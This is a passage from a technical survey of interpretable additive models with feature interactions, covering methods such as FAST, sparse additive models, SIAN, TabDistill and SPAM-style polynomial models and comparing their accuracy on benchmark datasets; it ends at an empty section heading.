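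Methods that split the work so differently could learn different functions, even when they predict about equally well. Di Cecco compared the curves for the California data from backfitting, a NAM, the shared network and boosted trees with a single split each. The curves agreed closely where there were many houses and diverged at extreme values, where there were few. The agreement is weaker evidence for features such as average rooms and average bedrooms, whose correlation is above 0.8. Di Cecco notes that for these features, it may partly reflect the methods' shared tendency toward smooth curves.

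### Gaussian processes with a kernel for each order

A Gaussian process can include interactions of every order without a separate function for each. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, give each feature $i$ its own kernel $k_i$. The kernel for order $n$ multiplies the kernels within every set of $n$ features and adds up the products:

$$k_{(n)}(x, x') = \sigma_n^2 \sum_{i_1 < \dots < i_n} k_{i_1}(x_{i_1}, x_{i_1}') \cdots k_{i_n}(x_{i_n}, x_{i_n}')$$

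The full kernel is the sum of the kernels for all interaction orders. The weight $\sigma_n^2$ controls how much of the function's variation comes from interactions of order $n$. Training sets these weights and the parameters of the single-feature kernels to the values that make the observed data most probable. An analyst can then plot the estimate of any single term.

With 30 features there are more than a billion products, but an algebraic identity avoids computing them one by one. If $z_i$ is the value of the kernel for feature $i$, the sum over all pairs is

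$$\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i z_i^2\Big].$$

Similar formulas build each higher order from the lower ones, and the total work grows only with the square of the number of features.

Duvenaud and colleagues tested the method on a known function, the sum of two sine waves, one per feature, with training points only in an L-shaped area. The model recovered both waves, attributed most of the variation to the first-order terms, and correctly predicted a peak far outside the L.

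The weights varied widely on real data. For the strength of concrete, 71% of the variation went to main effects, 13% to pairs and 14% to triples. For a dataset on diabetes among Pima women, 96% went to interactions of six features. This doesn't establish that six-way interactions exist, because a model with only main effects made slightly fewer errors on the same data (22.4% against 23.1%). The kernels for high orders overlap with those for low orders, so a six-feature term can absorb main effects. The same problem appears in the robot-arm data from the previous section, where 99.5% of the variation went to the interaction of all eight features, although three simpler terms are nearly enough. The weights also apply to whole orders, so even a reliable weight for pairs wouldn't show which pairs matter.

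### Ranking pairs with FAST

EBMs choose their pairs with FAST, a method that Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013. The most direct approach would be to fit a full surface for every pair and see which one helps most, but with thousands of pairs this takes too long. FAST replaces the surface with the simplest fit that can show an interaction:

1. Train the main effects and compute the errors that remain.
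2. For a given pair, cut each feature's range in two. The cuts divide the cases into four quadrants.
3. Predict the average remaining error in each quadrant, and calculate how much this reduces the sum of squared errors.
4. Try every combination of cuts and record the largest reduction.
5. Repeat for all pairs and rank them by this number.

If quadrant $r$ has $w_r$ cases whose errors add up to $t_r$, the reduction is

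$$\sum_{r=1}^{4} \frac{t_r^2}{w_r}.$$

Suppose an outcome in 100 people is the product of two independent risk factors, each present in half of them. The main effects leave an error of +0.25 for people with both factors or neither, and −0.25 for people with only one. Each quadrant contains 25 people and has a total error of ±6.25, so fitting it reduces the squared error by 6.25²/25 ≈ 1.56. The four quadrants together remove 6.25, which is all the remaining squared error. If the two features did not interact, the errors in each quadrant would average about zero, so the reduction would be close to zero.

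The method is fast mostly because it computes totals once and reuses them. One pass through the data gives the number of cases and the total error for every combination of bins. Running totals over these bins then give the same two figures for one quadrant under any choice of cuts, and subtraction gives them for the other three. Lou and colleagues use eight bins per feature for ranking, which leaves only 49 combinations of cuts to try.

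They tested FAST on 10,000 points from a formula with ten features and 11 interacting pairs. One term combines three features and another combines four, which gives nine of the pairs, and two further terms give one pair each. FAST ranked ten of the true pairs first but placed the last one below a false pair. That interaction was weak enough that earlier researchers, using 5,000 points, had not counted it as one. Two slower methods ranked all 11 first. One of them, the method of Sorokina and colleagues, compares a model that may use an interaction with one that may not. It took almost a week, while FAST took about ten seconds, including training the main effects.

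FAST ranked interactions less accurately in harder tests. Lou and colleagues generated random functions with 100 features and 1,000 interactions, many of them high-order. FAST needed at least a million data points to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With ten features, 25 interactions and a million points, its ranking was perfect in most trials.

Correlation between features causes a different kind of error. In one experiment, an irrelevant feature, $x_6$, had a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$. Since $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, FAST also selected the false pair of $x_2$ and $x_6$. The error shrank during training, but only because FAST had also selected the true pair, which fit the same pattern better.

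Ranking pairs is most clearly useful when there are far more of them than a model can include. On a dataset with 5,000 features, and about 12.5 million pairs, a model with only main effects had an error rate of 3.95%. Adding 1,000 random pairs lowered it to 3.53%, while adding the 1,000 pairs that FAST ranked highest instead lowered it to 2.91%.

Because FAST examines only two features at a time, it can miss higher-order interactions. If three independent features take the values −1 and +1 equally often, their product $x_1x_2x_3$ averages zero in all four quadrants of every pair. FAST would then give all three pairs a score near zero.

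### Penalising whole functions

Another approach fits all the candidate functions and lets a penalty remove most of them. In linear regression, the lasso does this by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The sparse additive model of Ravikumar and colleagues extends the idea to functions. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y - \sum_j f_j(x_j)\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(x_j)^2\big]}.$$

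The square root measures the size of the whole function $f_j$ by its typical contribution over the data, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the fit is penalized for including $f_j$.

The square root is essential because without it the penalty would be the squared size, and shrinking a small function would barely lower it. The model would then keep many tiny functions. With the square root, equal reductions in size lower the penalty equally, all the way down to zero.

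The algorithm is backfitting with one additional step. After smoothing the residuals for a feature, it computes the size $s$ of the resulting curve and multiplies the curve by $1 - \lambda/s$, or by zero if this number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a curve of size 0.25 shrinks to 60% of its height, and a curve of size 0.08 becomes zero.

Ravikumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability that the method selects exactly the right features approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if there are many more features than cases. In their simulations, only four features affected the outcome, out of 128 in one set of tests and 256 in another. The probability of selecting exactly these four appeared to rise abruptly once the sample reached a certain size. These results concern only main effects.

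COSSO, a slightly older method introduced by Lin and Zhang (2006) in *Component selection and smoothing in multivariate nonparametric regression*, already covered interactions. It also penalises a sum of sizes, but with one entry for every main effect and every pair, which makes 465 entries for 30 features. Its measure of size includes curvature, so the penalty is larger for a wiggly function than for a smooth one with equally large contributions. The sparse additive model handles smoothness separately from the size of the contributions, so an analyst can combine it with any smoother. According to *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013), Peter Radchenko and Gareth James extended the sparse additive model to pairs of features in 2010.

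A penalty can only remove functions that are already in the model. Enouen and Liu argue that this makes penalties impractical for higher-order interactions, where the number of candidate functions grows exponentially.

### The heredity rule

Many methods limit the number of candidates by considering an interaction only if the model already includes some or all of its lower-order terms. Under strong heredity, a pair qualifies if the model includes the main effects of both features. Under weak heredity, one of the two is enough. If the model includes 10 of 30 main effects, weak heredity leaves 245 of the 435 pairs, and strong heredity leaves 45. The reduction is greater for higher-order interactions. Of the 4,060 possible triples, at most 120 can satisfy strong heredity.

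The rule assumes that features matter separately if they matter jointly. Exclusive-or is the standard exception. Suppose a score is 1 if a person has exactly one of two risk factors, and 0 if they have both or neither. If the factors are independent and each occurs in half of the population, the score averages 0.5 both among people with the first factor and among people without it, and the same holds for the second factor. Neither factor has a main effect, so both versions of the rule discard the pair, although together the factors determine the score. FAST would find this pair easily, because it tests all pairs regardless of their main effects.

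The main effects cancel exactly only when half of people have each factor. If 90% have each factor, the score averages 0.1 among people with the first factor and 0.9 among people without it, which is a large main effect. In general, having one factor changes the average score by $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the share of people who have the other. Whether a heredity rule finds an interaction therefore depends on the population as well as the function. When the shares are close to 50%, the main effects are small and noise can easily hide them.

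Weak and strong heredity can also disagree. Enouen and Liu use the example $1 + x + xy$, with $x$ and $y$ independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. This function has a main effect of $x$ but none of $y$, so weak heredity keeps the pair and strong heredity drops it.

### Searching a trained network

Enouen and Liu's own method, SIAN, uses a form of heredity that does not depend on main effects. It starts from an ordinary neural network, which can learn interactions of any order without anybody listing them in advance. The steps are:

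1. Train an ordinary network on all the features.
2. Score every single feature by how strongly it affects the network's output, and keep those above a threshold.
3. Form pairs of features. A pair becomes a candidate if more than half of its subsets passed the threshold. Score the candidates and keep the strong ones.
4. Continue with triples and larger sets up to a chosen order, which is at most five in the experiments.
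5. Discard the network, and train an additive model with one small network for each selected set.

The scores come from Archipelago, an earlier method for detecting interactions. Archipelago scores a pair of features by comparing a real case with a baseline input. It computes the four-point difference between their values of the two features twice, once with all other features set to the case's values and once with them set to the baseline's. It then adjusts both differences for the distance between the values, squares them, and averages the squares. SIAN averages the scores over a set of validation cases, and uses the corresponding differences for larger sets of features.

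These scores solve the exclusive-or problem. Enouen and Liu prove that if the features take the values −1 and +1 and the network reproduces the true function exactly, the score of a set is the sum of the strengths of all interactions that contain it. Each feature in an exclusive-or therefore gets a positive score on its own, because changing it always changes the output, even if the changes cancel out on average. Both features pass the first stage, and the method then tests the pair.

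The same result implies that SIAN finds every true interaction and all of its subsets. But real networks only approximate the true function, so the threshold has to separate weak interactions from the network's errors. Enouen and Liu's experiments do not measure how often the method does this correctly, because they use real datasets, where the true interactions are unknown.

The selected terms make sense. For the number of bicycles rented in a city, the four highest-scoring terms were the hour, the hour combined with whether it was a working day, the working day and the temperature. The effects shown in two plots, one of the hour on working and non-working days and one of temperature, explained 84% of the variance. The first plot shows peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and steady afternoon demand on other days. To predict deaths in intensive care from 30 features, SIAN kept 45 of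 the 465 possible main effects and pairs.

### Distilling a foundation model

TabDistill replaces the network that SIAN trains for each dataset with a pretrained one, TabPFN. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. TabPFN is a large model trained on many synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. Jia and colleagues assume that it learned to recognise many kinds of interaction from the synthetic tables.

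For each row of the dataset, a method called SPEX hides different combinations of features and records how TabPFN's prediction changes. It fits a formula with few terms to these changes, and an index from game theory turns the terms into scores for sets of up to three features. TabDistill then counts the rows in which each set is among the important interactions, and passes the most frequent sets to an EBM. This favours interactions that affect many rows over those with a large effect on a few.

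Jia and colleagues compared seven versions of TabDistill, with different indices, against FAST and RuleFit, which extracts rules from decision trees. They used 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features, and gave the EBM between one and eight interactions. They ranked the nine methods by the accuracy of the resulting EBMs, with 1 as the best rank.

| Average rank | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
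|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (mean absolute error) | 3.52 | 4.64 | 5.16 |
| Classification (F1 score) | 3.05 | 3.81 | 4.31 |

However, FAST did slightly better than TabDistill with five and six interactions when classifiers were judged by how well they scored positive cases above negative ones. Ranking the methods also hides the size of the differences between them, which may be small on datasets with so few features. But TabDistill's choices were more stable. On one group of regression datasets, using 200 samples instead of 500 to select eight interactions left 82% of TabDistill's choices unchanged, compared with 55% of FAST's.

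Unlike FAST, the method can find interactions among three features. In data on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, it selected longitude, latitude and model type together, because the geographical pattern of prices differed for sport models.

None of this shows that the selected interactions are real. Jia and colleagues generated data from formulas with known interactions of up to three features and measured how accurately TabPFN predicted the outcomes. TabPFN did well, especially when the formula had very few terms. But they did not report whether TabDistill then selected the right interactions, and they acknowledge that it can pass on spurious interactions from the foundation model.

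### Measuring and discouraging interactions during training

The methods so far select terms and then train a model that cannot contain any others. Di Cecco's quadrilateral loss leaves the network unrestricted and penalises it for interactions. Take two houses from the data, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, and exchange one feature between them, such as the age of the house. Write $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ for the houses after the exchange of feature $i$. The quadrilateral residual is

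$$Q_i(x, \tilde{x}) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x}).$$

This is the four-point test again, now between one feature and all the others as a group, so the result is zero if age has no interactions. Conversely, if $Q_i$ is zero for every feature and every pair of inputs, the function is a sum of main effects, because replacing a feature with a fixed reference value then changes the output by an amount that depends only on that feature. Replacing the features one after another shows that the original output is a constant plus one such amount per feature.

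A test based on second derivatives would fail for many networks. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when interactions are strong. The four points of the quadrilateral usually lie on different linear pieces, so comparing the network's outputs at them reveals the interaction.

Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the average of $Q_i^2$ over random pairs of cases. On the California data, a small penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ removed 91% of the measured interaction and increased the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction increased the error to 0.470. On a dataset of 1,599 wines, moderate penalties improved accuracy in all ten repetitions, which suggests that the network had been fitting interactions to noise.

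Di Cecco also tracked each feature's interactions during training. Before the penalty took effect, latitude and longitude had the largest interaction values. The penalty then reduced them more than a thousandfold, but reduced the value for average occupancy, initially the smallest, only sixfold. Over 20 training runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's initial and final interaction values averaged 0.25. Di Cecco concludes that rankings by size poorly predict which interactions a penalised model will keep.

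Such rankings may still be a useful guide to which pairs to include in an additive model. Di Cecco attributes most of the accuracy that additive models lose on the California data to the joint effect of latitude and longitude. The penalty had almost eliminated the interactions of these two features, so an analyst who kept only the interactions that survived it would leave out the most useful one.

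The measure has other limits as a selection tool. It shows that a feature interacts, but not with which other features. An extension with eight points could score individual pairs, but Di Cecco did not try it, and the experiments did not check the measure against data with known interactions. Exchanging latitudes between Californian houses also creates houses in the sea again, so part of the penalty may apply to interactions that never affect a real prediction.

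## Polynomial and tensor models that keep every interaction

Any method that selects interactions can discard one that matters. Polynomial models avoid this risk by including every product of features up to a given size. This requires many weights, so the models store them in compressed form. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, used this approach to build the scalable polynomial additive model (SPAM) and trained it on data with up to 146,016 features.

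### From a table of weights to a few vectors

A polynomial with $d$ features has the form

$$P(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \sum_{i,j,l} w_{ijl}\, x_i x_j x_l + \dots$$

This is an additive model in which every component function is a weight times a product of features. The weights $w_{ij}$ form a $d \times d$ table, and the weights $w_{ijl}$ form a $d \times d \times d$ cube. The weights for products of $k$ factors form an array with $d^k$ entries, called a tensor of order $k$. With 1,000 features, there are a million weights for products of two factors and a billion for products of three. About half of the million are duplicates, since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same product and can have the same weight.

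SPAM shrinks the table by giving each feature a number $u_i$ and setting $w_{ij} = \lambda u_i u_j$, so that $d + 1$ numbers determine all the entries. The double sum then collapses into a square:

$$\sum_{i,j} \lambda u_i u_j\, x_i x_j = \lambda \Big(\sum_i u_i x_i\Big)^2 = \lambda \langle u, x\rangle^2$$

A table of this kind has rank one. It is too restrictive by itself, so SPAM adds up $r$ of them, each with its own vector $u$ and weight $\lambda$. The same trick works for larger products, and the part of the polynomial with $k$ factors becomes

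$$\sum_{s=1}^{r} \lambda_s \langle u_s, x\rangle^k.$$

With enough terms, this form can reproduce any symmetric tensor. Training learns the vectors directly, so the computer never has to store the full tensor. For 1,000 features, the numbers to learn are:

| | Every distinct weight | 10 terms | 100 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of two | 500,500 | 10,010 | 100,100 |
| Products of three | 167,167,000 | 10,010 | 100,100 |

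Predictions also become cheaper, because each term needs only one pass over the features.

For products of two features, the compressed form saves nothing once it reaches 500 terms, and an arbitrary symmetric table with 1,000 rows can need as many as 1,000 terms. Compression therefore helps only if a few terms come close to the best table. Dubey and colleagues assume that the weights $\lambda_s$ of the best polynomial fall off exponentially, in which case a few terms are enough. The weights did fall off this way in a SPAM that they trained to tell 200 bird species apart, but that model was already in compressed form, so its weights are weak evidence about the best unrestricted polynomial.

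### Reading an interaction from the vectors

Take two features and a single term with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $u = (2, 3)$. Expanding the square gives

$$0.5\,(2x_1 + 3x_2)^2 = 2x_1^2 + 6x_1x_2 + 4.5x_2^2.$$

The weight of $x_1x_2$ is $2\lambda u_1u_2 = 6$. The factor of 2 appears because expanding the square gives both $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$. With several terms, the weight is the sum of $2\lambda_s u_{s1}u_{s2}$ over all terms $s$.

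A single term cannot produce the interaction without the squares. The product of two risk factors from the earlier sections needs two terms:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The model needs $\lambda$ to produce the minus sign. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (Blondel, Ishihata and colleagues, 2016) shows that $\lambda$ can be absorbed into the vector when the power is odd, but that no real vector can make an even power negative.

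The individual vectors can suggest interactions that the full model doesn't have. For example, the function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has no interaction, but it equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. Both of those terms contain an interaction, and one has to sum the weights to see that the two cancel.

This freedom also complicates training. The training problem is not convex in general, so it may have inferior local solutions. Dubey and colleagues state that it is convex when the data and all parameters are non-negative, but an example with one feature contradicts this. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $u = 1$ gives $x^2$ a weight of 1, and so does setting $\lambda = 0.25$ and $u = 2$, but the point halfway between them gives a weight of about 1.4. If the first two fit the data perfectly, the midpoint does not, as it would have to in a convex problem. Dubey and colleagues found that ordinary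 gradient descent without the non-negativity constraint worked about as well. Blondel and colleagues replace $\lambda\langle u, x\rangle^2$ with $\langle u, x\rangle\langle v, x\rangle$. The model is then linear in $u$ when $v is fixed, and linear in $v$ when $u$ is fixed, so they can alternate between two easier problems.

### Degree and interaction order

The degree of a product is the number of its factors, including repeated ones, while its interaction order is the number of different features. For example, $x_1^2$ has degree 2 but is part of a main effect, and $x_1^2x_2$ has degree 3 but involves only two features. The order of a polynomial's interactions therefore cannot exceed its degree.

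With few features, the difference is large. The California house-price data have eight features, which form 120 distinct products of degree 3. Of these, 56 combine three features, 56 combine two, and eight are cubes. With yes/no features, the repeated factors disappear, because $x_1^2 = x_1$ when $x_1$ is 0 or 1. The term $2x_1^2$ in the example above would then add 2 to the first feature's linear weight, so an analyst has to combine such terms before reading a main effect.

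Factorization machines, which Steffen Rendle introduced in 2010 and which are common in recommender systems, also compress the weights with vectors, but they use only products of distinct features, as *Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2016) explains. Blondel and colleagues compute the sum over pairs by subtracting the squares, without listing each pair, using the identity that made additive Gaussian processes practical to compute in the previous section. The version for three features subtracts the products with repeated factors in a similar way. In these models, a term's degree equals its interaction order. The products still need purification, since $x_1x_2$ contains main effects unless the features are independent and centred.

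### Roots, curves and shared vectors

Products of numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than the numbers themselves. Features with values 0.5 and 0.6 have a product of 0.3, and each further factor shrinks it again. To keep all orders on a similar scale, SPAM replaces each feature in the degree-$k$ part with its $k$-th root and keeps the sign:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,|x_i|^{1/k}$$

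The interaction of 0.5 and 0.6 then becomes $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, their geometric mean.

When features are non-negative, rescaling makes the squared terms duplicate the linear ones, because the square of $\sqrt{x_1}$ is $x_1$. A rescaled SPAM of degree 2 whose features lie between 0 and 1 therefore cannot fit curved main effects, although an ordinary quadratic polynomial can.

The neural variant of SPAM restores the curves by passing each feature through a small network, as a neural additive model does, and building the products from the outputs. The joint contribution of two features is then a constant times $f_i(x_i)f_j(x_j)$. Each feature has one curve per degree and uses it in all its interactions of that degree. If age interacts with blood pressure and with blood sugar, both surfaces have the same profile along the age axis, stretched or flipped. An EBM's heat maps don't have this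 restriction. On a forest cover dataset, Dubey and colleagues found the one-curve version too inflexible and gave each feature eight curves.

*Additive Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (Rügamer, 2022) gives each feature a separate spline in every term and leaves out the squares. With 30 features and ten spline coefficients per curve, separate surfaces for all 435 pairs would take 43,500 coefficients, while five compressed terms take 1,500. A recursive formula extends the method to larger groups of features, and the computation still grows only in proportion to the number of features.

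With many classes, each would normally need its own polynomial. SPAM lets all classes share the vectors $u_s$ for products of two or more features and gives each class its own weights $\lambda_s$, constant and linear part. In one experiment on the bird data, which have 278 yes/no attributes such as beak shape, Dubey and colleagues used 800 terms. For all 200 species, the shared vectors and separate weights come to about 380,000 numbers, compared with 7.8 million for separate tables. Using 800 terms for a single species would not save any numbers, because 278 terms can reproduce any such 278-by-278 table.

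### Images and time series

SPAM takes a list of features, so using it on an image requires flattening the grid of pixels into a list. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model* that this destroys spatial information. Their model, TPAM, keeps the grid. Its basic version, T-TPAM, replaces each vector $u_s$ with an array $U_s$ of the same shape as the image. It then multiplies $U_s$ and the image entry by entry, adds up the results and raises the sum to the $k$-th power.

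T-TPAM keeps the shape of the image but can represent exactly the same functions as SPAM, because multiplying two 28 × 28 grids entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same number as doing so with two lists of 784 entries. The parameter counts that Chen and colleagues derive for the two models are also identical. T-TPAM could fit the images equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. Any difference in accuracy between the two models must come from how they were tuned and trained.

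The other versions do use the layout. V-TPAM builds each array from one vector for the rows and one for the columns, so a pixel's weight is its row's number times its column's number. A 96 × 96 image with three colour channels has 27,648 values, but V-TPAM describes an array of this shape with 96 + 96 + 3 = 195 numbers, using a third vector for the channels. On images of this size, V-TPAM had about 0.1 million parameters and SPAM about 11 million. The restriction is severe, since one such array can mark out a rectangle or a vertical bar but not a diagonal stroke. For a multichannel time series, the two vectors correspond to channels and time points.

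PT-TPAM slides small arrays across the image, using the same weights at every position as a convolutional filter does, and combines the results with a linear layer. On two sets of colour photographs, patches of 8 × 8 pixels that moved two pixels at a time worked well. Pixels more than seven rows apart never fall in the same patch of this size, so the model contains no interaction between them. MPT-TPAM restores these distant interactions by adding patches of other sizes, including one that covers the whole image.

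*A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) also learns arrays that match the shape of the input, and uses penalties to remove unneeded arrays and set parts of the others to zero. The remaining parts show which regions of the input the model uses. But a neural network then processes the results, so the prediction is not a sum of terms that can be read separately.

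### What the compression costs

Because the interactions share vectors, their weights cannot vary independently. A single term with $\lambda = 1$ and $u = (1, 2, 3)$ gives the three pairs weights of 4, 6 and 12. A single term cannot represent a case where the first feature interacts with each of the other two but those two do not interact with each other, because setting the third weight to zero would also set one of the first two to zero. Adding terms relaxes this constraint but adds back parameters that sharing had removed.

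In *tensorFM*, Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues (2026) tested a model for categorical data, such as advertising records, on interactions that have no pattern. The model gives each value of a feature, such as a particular country, a short vector, and uses a compressed tensor for each order of interaction to hold the strength of the interactions between features. For the test, they created three features with 20 possible values each and assigned a random yes/no label to each of the 8,000 combinations. With a million data points, a lookup table would predict the labels perfectly. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, tensorFM scored 70 and a pairwise factorization machine scored 66. This is unsurprising because tensorFM had only about 600 parameters to represent 8,000 random labels. Real interactions are presumably more regular, but a compressed model can miss the irregular ones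 even though it formally includes them.

The ties can also help, especially when data are scarce. Nemati, Huang and Xu (2025), in *LIT-LVM*, simulated 1,000 cases with interactions that were close to low rank. With 40 features, and so 780 pairs, a standard penalised regression estimated the weights well. With 50 features there were 1,225 pairs, more than the number of cases, and its error rose sharply. Their own method remained accurate. It gives each pair its own weight $\theta_{ij}$ and adds a penalty for departing from the low-rank pattern:

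$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} \big(\theta_{ij} - \langle z_i, z_j\rangle\big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is a short vector for feature $i$. With a very large $\lambda$, the method becomes a factorization machine. Nemati and colleagues found that the method predicted better than a factorization machine with sparse weights on all 22 real datasets they tried, which suggests that exact low rank is often too rigid. When they added enough noise to a simulation to destroy the low-rank pattern, the best penalty was close to zero.

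The method loses the compression in exchange for this flexibility, because it has to store a weight for every pair. Dubey and colleagues' largest dataset contains newsgroup messages and has one feature per word. Its 146,016 features form 10.7 billion pairs, but a SPAM with 100 terms represents all their weights with fewer than 15 million numbers.

A compressed model is also harder to read, because it rarely gives any interaction a weight of exactly zero. Dubey and colleagues address this with a penalty on the absolute values of the vectors' entries. If no vector has non-zero entries for both features of a pair, the pair drops out. On the bird data, the model remained competitive with only 6% of the possible pairs, but that is still about 2,300, far more than the ten in the pneumonia model. An analyst can look at the largest interactions, but many small ones may together outweigh them.

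### Other ways to arrange the products

*TNLearn* (2026), a software package, handles powers of single features separately from products across features, and compresses only the products. *PolySAE* (2026) applies low-rank polynomials to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break down a neural network's internal activity into recognisable features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder adds these features up, while PolySAE also lets them interact.

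*(MPO)²* (Ciolli, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of rank-one terms with a chain of small tensors. Earlier chains had one link per feature, so the result could depend on the order in which the features were listed. In this chain, each link corresponds to one factor of the product and connects to all features. When a model does not force the weights to be symmetric, a product of six different features can appear in 720 orderings, each with its own weight, and only the sum of these weights matters. An optional mask in *(MPO)²* keeps one ordering and removes the others, so each product has a single weight to read.

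Their model predicted better than an existing symmetric rank-one model on all ten regression datasets. For the strength of concrete, it explained 84% of the variance, compared with 49% for the symmetric model. However, a rank-one model with different vectors for each factor, which Ciolli and colleagues trained with their own procedure, explained 85%. Much of the gap may therefore come from the symmetric form or from training rather than from the limits of rank-one terms in general.

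*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) drops the separation into main effects, pairs and triples. Each term of its model is a product of one function per feature, so a single term can contain interactions of all orders. Such a product is hard to interpret if its factors can be negative, because a negative factor for age can reverse the effect of the factor for blood pressure. The model therefore uses only positive factors and obtains negative effects by subtracting one product from another. A larger factor then always increases its own product, but the feature's effect on the prediction still depends on the other features, since the same feature may also increase the product that is subtracted.

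## How much accuracy interactions add

A model with interactions can fit everything the same model can fit without them, and more. Its accuracy on new data may still rise or fall, because the extra terms can also fit noise. The fairest way to measure the gain is to train the same kind of model with and without interactions on the same data. Comparing both with an opaque model then shows how much accuracy each still lacks.

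### From main effects to pairs

When Lou and colleagues introduced their pairwise models in 2013, they reported that the best of them performed almost as well as the best unrestricted models on several real datasets. Later tests support this for some datasets and not for others. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compares EBMs with and without pairs on 24 datasets. It also includes XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, whose trees can combine many features. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on six of the 14 regression datasets:

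| Prediction task | EBM, main effects only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles rented per hour | 100.2 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Noise from aircraft wings | 4.54 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| California house prices | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Severity of Parkinson's symptoms | 4.73 | 3.02 | 1.86 |
| Wine quality | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Skill of video-game players | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On the first three tasks, pairs close 75% to 83% of the accuracy gap between main effects and XGBoost, with only ten pairs for the bicycles, five for the aircraft noise and eight for the houses. For wine, they close only about a quarter of the gap. For the video-game players, XGBoost does worse than main effects alone, so there is no gap to close.

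Pairwise interactions mattered less in classification. Adding them raised accuracy from 88.7% to 95.9% in predicting which customers would leave a company, and from 82.7% to 87.0% in telling speech sounds apart. On the other eight datasets, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +1.7 percentage points. It fell on two small medical datasets, with 106 and 349 patients, and both drops were within the variation between test splits.

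In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a similar divide. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently ahead in regression, but no method led reliably in classification.

Part of the reason may be that accuracy depends only on which class a model picks, so an interaction that changes the score without changing the predicted class adds nothing to accuracy. But this can't explain everything, because gains can also be small on a measure that depends on the scores themselves. Dubey and colleagues measured how often a model trained on loan repayment data ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding pairs to an EBM raised this figure only from 79.85% to 79.98%.

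### Three or more features

Dubey and colleagues also compared their neural SPAM at orders 2 and 3 with a NAM that used networks of the same design. A NAM has only main effects. The first row shows errors, so lower is better. The loan row shows the ranking measure just described, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Order 1 (NAM) | Order 2 | Order 3 | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
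| California house prices | 0.572 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.501 | 0.443 |
| Loan repayment | 79.9% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| 200 bird species | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 71.9% |
| 1,486 bird species | 41.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 45.8% | – |
| Type of forest cover | 73.6% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 96.9% | 88.6% |

In the first four rows, the order-2 model does slightly better than the neural network, and adding third-order interactions changes little. Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairwise interactions are usually enough to match a neural network. However, XGBoost is sometimes a stronger opaque model than a neural network. For house prices, its error is about 10% lower than the order-2 model's.

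Forest cover is the exception, because third-order interactions add almost 11 points. Giving each feature eight curves instead of one raises the order-3 model's accuracy further, to 94.1%. A NAM, which has no interactions, reached only 75.5% with eight curves per feature, so the extra curves are not enough by themselves.

Enouen and Liu reported that their SIAN models, which have terms of up to five features, were about as accurate as leading methods on several large datasets. They present the choice of the maximum number of features per term as a trade-off, because a simpler model can generalise better than a full neural network.

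*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies certified explanations, but it also reports the accuracy of neural additive models of orders 2, 3 and 4 on the bicycle data. Accuracy rose from 91.63% at order 2 to 91.80% at order 3 and 92.95% at order 4. The first increase is 17 more correct predictions in 10,000, which could easily be chance.

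The second step is larger, but the models' sparsity limit changed along with the order. Chains of interactions could link at most four features at order 2, five at order 3 and six at order 4, so some of the gain may come from allowing more interactions of every size. An order-2 model with all possible pairs scored 92.32%, better than the sparse order-3 model. Across nine datasets, though, the model with all pairs was more accurate than the sparse order-2 model on only two, less accurate on three and equal on four.

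In the first table, XGBoost's error on the bicycle data is 28% lower than that of the EBM with pairs, which suggests that pairs don't capture everything in the data. This is only a hint that interactions among three or more features matter, because XGBoost also differs from an EBM in other ways.

### The average degree of interaction

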